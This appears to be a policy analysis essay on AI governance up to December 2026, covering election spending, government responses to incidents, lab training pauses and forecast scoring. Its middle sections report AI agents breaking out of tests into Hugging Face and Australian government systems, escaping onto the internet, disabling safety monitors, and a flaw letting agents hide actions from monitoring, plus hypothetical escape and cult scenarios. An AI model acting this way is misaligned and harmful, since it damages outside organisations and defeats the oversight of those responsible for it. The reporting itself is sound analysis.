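Sacks was not persuaded, and in August 2026 he repeated his claim that Amodei was using fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow and that would hurt start-ups and open models (Fortune, 2026).

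He is partly right. Anthropic first published a safety framework in 2023, so a law that requires one creates little new work for it and more for a less careful competitor. But the competitors that have to follow SB 53's main rules are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which hardly need protection from Anthropic. The charge would be much stronger if Anthropic had campaigned for a law that put the same burden on a start-up with ten employees.

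### Safe seats and a lost primary

The dispute moved into the 2026 elections through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

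NDTV Profit published these totals just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| **Best-known success** | Defeat of Alex Bores in New York | Election of Scott Wiener in California |
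| **Best-known failure** | Defeat of Darline Graham in South Carolina | Defeat of Bores |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but win rates are poor measures of influence. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning anyway, and eight who each had a 25 percent chance, would expect about 41 wins out of 48, or 85 percent, even if its money changed no votes. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Shortly before election day, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

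The Democratic primary in Manhattan is more informative because the outcome was in doubt. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost in June. His defeat was a warning to other legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

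It was less successful in the competitive general election race where it spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that Republicans had expected to keep. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. But Public First's money may not have decided those races either, and Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' advertisements largely avoided AI.

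Donating to a candidate who is sure to win can still make sense if the donor wants access afterwards. But some politicians supported by Leading the Future have still favoured AI regulation. Ben McAdams, one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds backed state AI rules after the group had spent over $2 million supporting his campaign for governor of Florida. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

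The evidence suggests that AI companies have used their influence more to weaken or prevent rules than to create them, with only partial success. Lobbying helped to defeat SB 1047 and remove the audits from SB 53, but the industry couldn't get Congress to override state laws. Some AI money now goes to Public First, which supports stricter rules, but its task is harder because passing a federal law takes much more political support than blocking one.

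## Did serious incidents change what governments did?

Many people who want stricter AI rules expected that an accident, or "warning shot," would frighten voters and politicians, and that governments would then adopt the rules that years of argument had not persuaded them to adopt. The summer of 2026 was the first serious test of this idea.

### The oil spill and the pandemic

In Hobbhahn's 2022 scenario, the public forgets an AI-made virus as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. The scenario also includes accidents that seem less far-fetched now. In one, a model tries to start a cult that would free it, then tries to escape from its data center. In another, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and then contacts ordinary people about taking part in an unspecified experiment. Hobbhahn thought that even billions of dollars of damage would stay in the news for only a few days, because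 the people reading the news would be the same despite the change in technology.

Schubert expected much more alarm, because people would take an accident with a strange and fast-improving technology as a sign of worse to come.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares doubted that alarm would achieve much, and treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, to do everything possible to make governments sensible about biological risks. Gain-of-function research was an obvious target. By 2022, he thought they had managed "approximately nothing".

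He thought this should have been the easy case. A pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments often funded the research themselves, so they could stop much of it by ending the funding, and he thought its only real supporters were a handful of researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments failed in the easy case, he saw little reason to expect them to succeed with AI. He had some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis, but wanted to know why they would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

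One reader objected that governments had dealt firmly with some threats, such as terrorism after 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug, and poorly guarded Soviet weapons, in some cases before anything had gone wrong. This reader thought the response depends on details such as whether the danger affects decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether officials have a workable option ready. Another reader argued that the same government can be good at one thing and bad at something easier, so COVID was only one piece of evidence.

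A defender of Soares replied that controlling AGI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to perform better than they ever had. This makes Soares's view harder to refute, because a government response could be strong by historical standards and still fail.

Others disputed the word "nothing". A British reader had found pandemic policy quite easy to influence, and another reader pointed out that activists normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years. Later events gave the second point some support. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order came five years after the pandemic began, it covers only federal funding, and the next president could revoke it. Soares could reasonably call it far too little, though it was more than he had seen in 2022.

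### Agents outside their tests

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

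On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

The Australian incident happened in June but became public later. An OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into three government websites and opened non-public files containing general data about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI didn't notice until August and told the government in September by emailing a low-level public inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week earlier.

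None of these incidents was quite the unmistakable signal that some people had hoped for. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an adequate warning shot would show a model subverting security in a way that only makes sense if it is misaligned and trying to escape. The agents of 2026 went where they weren't allowed to, but a sceptic could say that those at Hugging Face were trying too hard to understand a test, and that the one in Australia was trying too hard to finish its task.

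*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes earlier failures to disagreement, even among experts, about what was happening. It argues that warning shots mostly move people who have already worked out what such events would mean. In 2026, though, the basic facts weren't in dispute, since OpenAI accepted responsibility and apologised to Australia.

### What officials did

| 2026 | Response | Kind | Already under way before the incidents were public? |
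|---|---|---|---|
| June | The United States temporarily restricts exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding act | Yes |
| July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Yes, the sponsors published a draft in June |
| August | Australia's parliament sets up a committee on AI | Inquiry | It came after the Hugging Face attack but before news of the Medicare breach |
| From August | The European AI Office formally asks developers for information, including about their test environments | Inquiry with legal force | Its powers were, but some questions responded to the incidents |
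| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI over Hugging Face | Inquiry | No |
| September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complains to Altman about the Medicare breach | Words | No |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | Words | Unclear |
| 30 September | An FTC official confirms an investigation of the leading AI labs | Inquiry | Yes, according to Axios |
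| 10 November | Australia accepts a review's 18 recommendations and announces mandatory rules for frontier AI | Proposal | No |
| 18 November | A House of Commons committee calls for an AI safety bill | Proposal | Yes, it was taking evidence by April |

The American export restrictions were the most forceful action in the table, and they came before the public knew about any of these incidents. The European requests relied on a 2024 law. Hawley's is the only inquiry that clearly resulted from the Hugging Face attack, since the FTC had reportedly started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

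Governments had in fact been worried since the spring, partly because Anthropic's Mythos seemed so good at hacking. Britain and Australia announced an agreement on 25 May, described by Britain's technology department in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). Australia's Home Affairs department issued a compulsory advisory to government agencies the same month. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, it warned that AI was cutting the time between the discovery of a security flaw and an attack from days to hours. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, urged leaders to act immediately, as ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) explains. (ASD is the Australian agency responsible for cyber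 defence.)

This early activity fits Barnett's view that governments respond to what AI can do before it has done much harm. It also means that the incidents can't explain everything that followed, though they probably strengthened efforts that had already begun. For example, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited agents that had broken out of tests and entered government systems as a reason public trust in AI had fallen.

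Wiblin thinks two events did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. They were the hack of Hugging Face by hundreds of agents and the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. If Wiblin is right, the resignation had an effect comparable to that of the hack, which suggests that incidents need credible people to explain why they matter.

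### Australia writes a plan

Australia's response was the most direct. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", although he thought its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His department led a rapid review across several agencies, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

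The same day, ministers announced that they would legislate for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties for companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and keep complying as the rules change. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

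All six duties reflect advice the parliamentary committee had sent Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

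The review went further on criminal law, suggesting that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence resembles the duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047.

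OpenAI itself probably won't face any penalty. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police gave parliament a different reason for not investigating. They said nobody had formally reported a crime, even though the prime minister had complained to OpenAI's chief executive.

The government hasn't settled how quickly or how openly companies must report incidents. A company that expects a fine for every incident has a reason to keep quiet, so the review recommended exploring limits on how officials can use what companies tell them. The committee's final report, which was out by 24 November according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, similarly proposes that regulators couldn't base a penalty on what companies had to disclose, but could investigate independently and punish what they found. This seems a sensible compromise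 if the regulator has enough staff to investigate.

The final report contains 46 recommendations, including one for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. But Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that none of them changes current law. The November announcement came without a draft bill, a start date, a definition of a frontier AI company or an amount for the fines.

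Geography is also a problem, because an agent running on American servers can reach an Australian website whether or not its developer does business in Australia. The committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. This would depend on cooperation from countries such as the United States, whose government has preferred voluntary measures.

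### Three Mile Island, 1979

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a useful comparison because it also frightened people far more than it hurt them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent instructions to operators of similar reactors within days, and in May it ordered several of those reactors to stay shut until their owners had made changes. A presidential commission reported at the end of October, seven months after the accident. The regulator adopted stricter emergency planning rules in August 1980, almost 17 months after the accident.

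It is too early to say that the incidents failed to produce new rules. By 4 December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, and on a timetable like that of 1979, new rules would arrive in late 2027. Governments had been quick to study the problem, and Australia announced a plan about two months after learning of the Medicare breach.

Governments were much slower to give orders, though. The American nuclear regulator already licensed every reactor and could keep one shut without waiting for Congress, but no Western government licenses frontier AI. The European AI Office can restrict a model in extreme cases, but so far it has only asked questions.

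This supports the reader who told Soares that a government's response depends on whether it has an option ready. Wiblin similarly advises people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think before the next shock, because he thinks willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is today. After a severe incident, he also expects lawmakers who know little about AI to join the debate. A law written in a hurry could easily be a bad one at that point, since he expects the public to be angry enough to welcome rules that disrupt the companies.

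### Schubert's alarm, Soares's doubts

Public attention has lasted much longer than Hobbhahn's few days. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities nearly doubled between August and October, and members of parliament in Britain and Australia were still writing about the incidents in November. But companies kept disclosing new cases, so it is impossible to know how long people would have remembered the Hugging Face attack without them.

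Schubert was right about the alarm and apparently about the reason for it. Albanese called the effects of the Medicare breach minor but added that there might be "more serious implications" in other areas, which people rarely say about an oil spill.

Soares was right that alarm doesn't easily turn into control. By 4 December, none of the governments in the table had brought a new binding rule on AI developers into force because of the incidents. The evidence also supports his point about commercial interests. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, the incidents led to calls for tighter oversight in the United States and abroad, but Trump urged the industry to police itself, on the advice of executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the industry most of its chips.

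Australia's plan is the best evidence against Soares, because the government promised compulsory evaluations and a regulator in response to a minor breach. If parliament passes the plan in a strong form, Soares will have underestimated what a warning shot can do in a country with few AI companies of its own to protect. Even then, the law would fall far short of the halt that MIRI wants.

Another reader of Soares's post had suggested that a warning shot might lead the AI companies to slow down even if governments changed nothing, a possibility Soares left out. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the summer's incidents.

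## Did anyone agree to slow down?

Campaigners had been asking AI companies to stop for about three years before any of them did. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the main developers, and governments were to impose it if the developers wouldn't agree quickly. The open letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including Yoshua Bengio's and Elon Musk's.

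The proposed pause was narrower than many people remember. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said companies could keep selling their existing systems and doing most of their research. During the six-month pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and governments would start setting up regulators.

The organisers may not have expected the companies to agree to pause. The letter pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. But that September Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the *Guardian* he had wanted to make it socially acceptable to voice a fear that people were keeping to themselves, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does.

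### Why critics expected it to fail

Many critics thought nobody would comply with the pause. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and there was no inspector to catch companies that cheated. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed the pause because he thought Chinese companies would use the time to catch up.

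Others worried that chipmakers would keep working during a pause and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. If the computing power available for the largest training run grew fourfold every year, the first new model after a six-month pause could use twice as much computing power as the last one. After a three-year pause, it could use 64 times as much, and everyone would face one big jump instead of a series of smaller steps that they could learn from.

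Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study AI's existing harms thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. They expected talk of powerful future minds to distract from exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and that six months was nowhere near enough time to solve alignment. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data center. A longer pause would meet his objection but make the problem with chips worse, so no length could satisfy everybody.

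### A debate among the worried

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. The organiser already thought the letter was unlikely to stop anyone, though it had made slowing AI a serious topic (West, 2023, *Debate series*). Scott Alexander wrote in an overview on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that everyone taking part thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible or whether it would help.

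Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with another participant, David Manheim, that the world needed to pause large training runs through an agreement between countries and international companies. Holly Elmore wanted campaigners to take the case to the public instead of relying on quiet influence. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, expected a pause to backfire. She thought researchers mostly learn how to align models by experimenting on the newest ones. She also thought any realistic pause would cover only some countries and push the work into less careful countries. Barnett worried that enforcing a pause without an end date would require something close to a world government, which could itself be a disaster.

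Alexander also described a compromise called a surgical pause. The careful companies would keep building more advanced models until researchers could learn something about dangerous models from them, then stop for as long as their lead allowed. This would produce more safety research per month of delay. But the companies would have to recognise the right moment to stop, and Yudkowsky's 2017 essay was largely about why people don't recognise such moments.

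No company paused in 2023. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, although he said OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Musk launched his own AI company in July. Few models clearly better than GPT-4 came out during the proposed six-month pause, because competitors needed longer to build them. The critics were right that companies wouldn't comply, but the organisers got the wider debate they wanted, including the extinction statement in May and the summit in November.

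### From pausing to pacing

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, rather than for a fixed period. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but not the heads of the leading labs.

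The next big call came from inside those labs in July 2026, when more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to press headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. They asked the US government to help the world pace AI development deliberately. They wanted it to create the means of slowing everyone down together, and weren't asking their own employers to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

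On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first proposal immediately.

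Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the alignment of that period's models was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. His position is close to the surgical pause, and he has a point about alignment research. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant for setting up regulators and shared safety rules. Governments could have started on these with the models that existed then, and in 2026 they still lacked most of them.

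The reaction was warm at first. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

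The United States and China, the two governments whose support Amodei most needed, both rejected his plan to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's answer, "whoever wins AI wins", and a complaint in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that the plan was meant to hold China back.

In theory, the companies could have slowed down without governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles. A court might also treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

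### What stopped in 2026

| Company | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic,** February | Mythos's hacking ability | General release of Mythos | About four months | Yes, in June |
| **OpenAI,** August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Part of the training of models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Yes |
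| **Anthropic,** August | Break-ins by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Probably |
| **OpenAI,** September | A research model's escape onto the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| **OpenAI,** September | Internal tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The release planned for October | Open-ended | Not known |
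| **Anthropic,** November | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

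The September pause was broader, but it is over. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. OpenAI fixed what it found, cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models and restarted after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but other reports put it on the 20th, which fits the 11 days.)

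So even a pause of less than two weeks can be useful if the problem is bad security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause was enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked this.

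Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race between American companies, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and over 100 more employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also begun experimenting with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

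Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more skeptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, before presenting it as safety leadership. It also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The post still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right. The delay is probably real, but outsiders have to take its length and purpose on trust.

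### Measured against the letter

In 2023 the signatories asked every leading lab to stop at the same time for six months, in a way that others could check. In 2026 each company stopped alone and decided for itself when to start again. Except for the largest run, OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a seventh of the time requested in the letter. Incidents prompted all of the pauses except Anthropic's hold on Mythos and its November delay, whereas the signatories wanted companies to stop before anything had gone wrong.

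The critics who said that nobody would comply were therefore right, so far, that companies wouldn't slow down together, but too pessimistic about companies acting alone. A developer will stop for a while when its own models get out of control, and sometimes when it only fears they might, but its rivals carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September, so OpenAI kept selling new models while its training was paused.

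The objection about China remains untested. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, while the pause requested in 2023 would use up at least half. The objection about stockpiled chips is also untested, because companies kept using their chips for smaller experiments and customers' requests.

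Warnings about extinction don't seem to have drawn attention away from AI's everyday harms. Congress passed its deepfake law two years after the letter, and voters in 2026 still talked more about jobs and power bills than about extinction. Campaigners against everyday harms might have achieved more if they hadn't had to compete for attention, but the companies' wish to move fast hinders both causes.

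Yudkowsky's complaint that six months is too short has some unlikely support from Amodei, who now wants a year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

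The proposals have at least become more specific. Amodei wants a federal law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies could raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards worked. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

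The Trump administration has so far pressed for better controls without trying to change the speed of development. On 3 December its officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Auditors and embedded evaluators could make a future pause verifiable, which was the part of the 2023 request that companies were least equipped to meet. Anthropic has started working with evaluators, but they can't verify a slowdown until a company commits to one.

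## Can these predictions be scored if the warnings changed the outcome?

The critics who said that no AI company would pause looked more right in 2023 than they do now. How accurate many other predictions about society's response to AI seem also depends on when someone checks them, as with Barnett's prediction that rules would get stricter and broader as AI improved.

| Scored on | Evidence for tighter rules | Evidence against | Verdict |
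|---|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2023** | Biden's executive order; the EU's deal on the AI Act | No statute on frontier models in force in the West | Looks right |
| **30 June 2025** | The AI Act is law; New York's legislature has passed the RAISE Act | Newsom has vetoed SB 1047, Trump has revoked Biden's order, and the House has voted to ban state AI laws for ten years | Looks wrong in the United States |
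| **4 December 2026** | Laws in California, New York and Illinois; the EU can fine developers | Congress has passed no law on frontier safety | Partly right |

AI models improved throughout this period, so stalled technology can't explain the bad verdict in 2025. The verdict can depend on the exact day chosen, since the US Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws on 1 July 2025. It also depends on the place, since the EU was the only place where the rules were closer to taking full effect on each date than on the one before.

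Barnett set no deadline for this general claim. He told a reader that he was predicting a trajectory, meaning how well society would respond at any time given what AI could do by then. That makes a brief reversal less damaging to his view, but it also lets his supporters answer any bad year by asking for more time. A fair test would require choosing in advance which dates, countries and kinds of rules count.

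### Other ways to misjudge a prediction

Vague wording can make a forecast hard to score even if it has a probability and a deadline. One commenter under Barnett's essay gave a 40 percent chance that, by late 2025, respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly indicate that Biden's order had been largely unhelpful or disappointing. It is unclear who counts as respected or how many camps are enough. Trump had also revoked the order by then, and it isn't obvious whether being revoked early makes an order unhelpful.

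People also read scenarios as if they were forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI development step by step, with one ending in which systems far better than people at every mental task kill almost everyone and another in which they stay under control. Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as how involved governments would get, but that many of the details were individually unlikely.

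Lifland illustrated the problem with an extraordinary event that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 percent, but a story made up only of the most likely next steps would leave it out and be too uneventful. The scenario also has 10,000 people protesting against AI in late 2026. If only 6,000 turned up, the number would be wrong, but the prediction of public anger would still be right.

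Selective quotation can make a forecaster's record look better or worse than it is. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says of a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, "He got it all right." The next lines list exceptions, including the date of America's chip export controls and a predicted rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Either part could be quoted accurately without the other.

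A conditional claim can't be scored if its condition never comes true. Barnett raised his forecast of US rules on AI deception to 75–94 percent for the case where AI transforms the world before 2035. If that doesn't happen, the raised forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

Whether a response was adequate is the hardest thing to judge, because the answer depends on how hard AI is to control. Suppose new rules halve the risk of catastrophe. Someone who had put the risk at 1 percent might be fairly satisfied with half a percent, but someone who had put it at 50 percent would still see a 25 percent chance of disaster. A commenter on Barnett's essay found the measures of 2023 only slightly encouraging. He wrote that engineers on other dangerous projects can usually explain how their systems work and predict what they will do, and that without that kind of understanding, "little short of a Stop"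 would reduce his alarm much. He suspected that people disagreed about how competent society was mostly because they disagreed about how hard alignment is. Barnett said something similar about his own differences with people who wanted a pause.

The same problem affects surveys. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, most of whom thought AI governance was failing. But they were split over where AI is heading, so they were probably judging governments by quite different standards.

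### Squaring the error

Precise forecasts avoid some of these problems. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all of a person's forecasts. Here *p* is the probability the person gave an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. A campaigner might still exaggerate, because a frightening number attracts more attention.

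Few people attach probabilities to predictions about AI policy. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, counts its 2023 prediction of "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" as correct, but it gave no probability. Readers therefore can't tell how confident the forecasters were or calculate a Brier score.

Two forecasts come closer to what scoring requires. Looking back on November 2023, Kai Zenner put the chance of a deal on the AI Act at no more than 10 percent. In March 2026, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, put the chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research, as it begins to do in the AI 2027 scenario, at 9 percent. That forecast is part of a set of questions called *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, on which betting closes on 31 December.

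| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zenner:** a deal on the AI Act | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | Happened, so 0.81 |
| **Manifold traders:** China nationalises AI research | 9% | 0.83 | 0.01 | Open |
| **Barnett:** US rules on AI deception before 2035 | 60–90% | 0.16–0.01 | 0.36–0.81 | Open |

Zenner's score is terrible, but it is weak evidence about his judgment. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a forecaster's average score means little until it covers many forecasts. He also gave the figure after the deal had survived, when low odds made a better story.

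A precise question can still fail to capture what people disagree about. Barnett also put his forecast about deception on Manifold, and one of his critics bet that it would come true but expected that finding and fixing deception in AI would remain mostly unsolved in 2035. He and Barnett disagreed more about whether the problem would be solved, especially if AI safety advocates didn't intervene, than about whether the rules would exist.

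### Grading "AI 2027"

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable things, such as test scores and company valuations, had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months at that rate. Most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo hardly graded politics. The closest they came was grading the race between American companies. They had imagined a leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and found a lead of 0 to 2 months. In one passage of the scenario, the leading company assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. They graded what that passage said about hacking and biological weapons, but not the assurance. By late November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published another grading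 on its blog.

This gap is understandable because their grading covered only 2025, and most of the scenario's politics happens in 2027, when China steals the leading company's model and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

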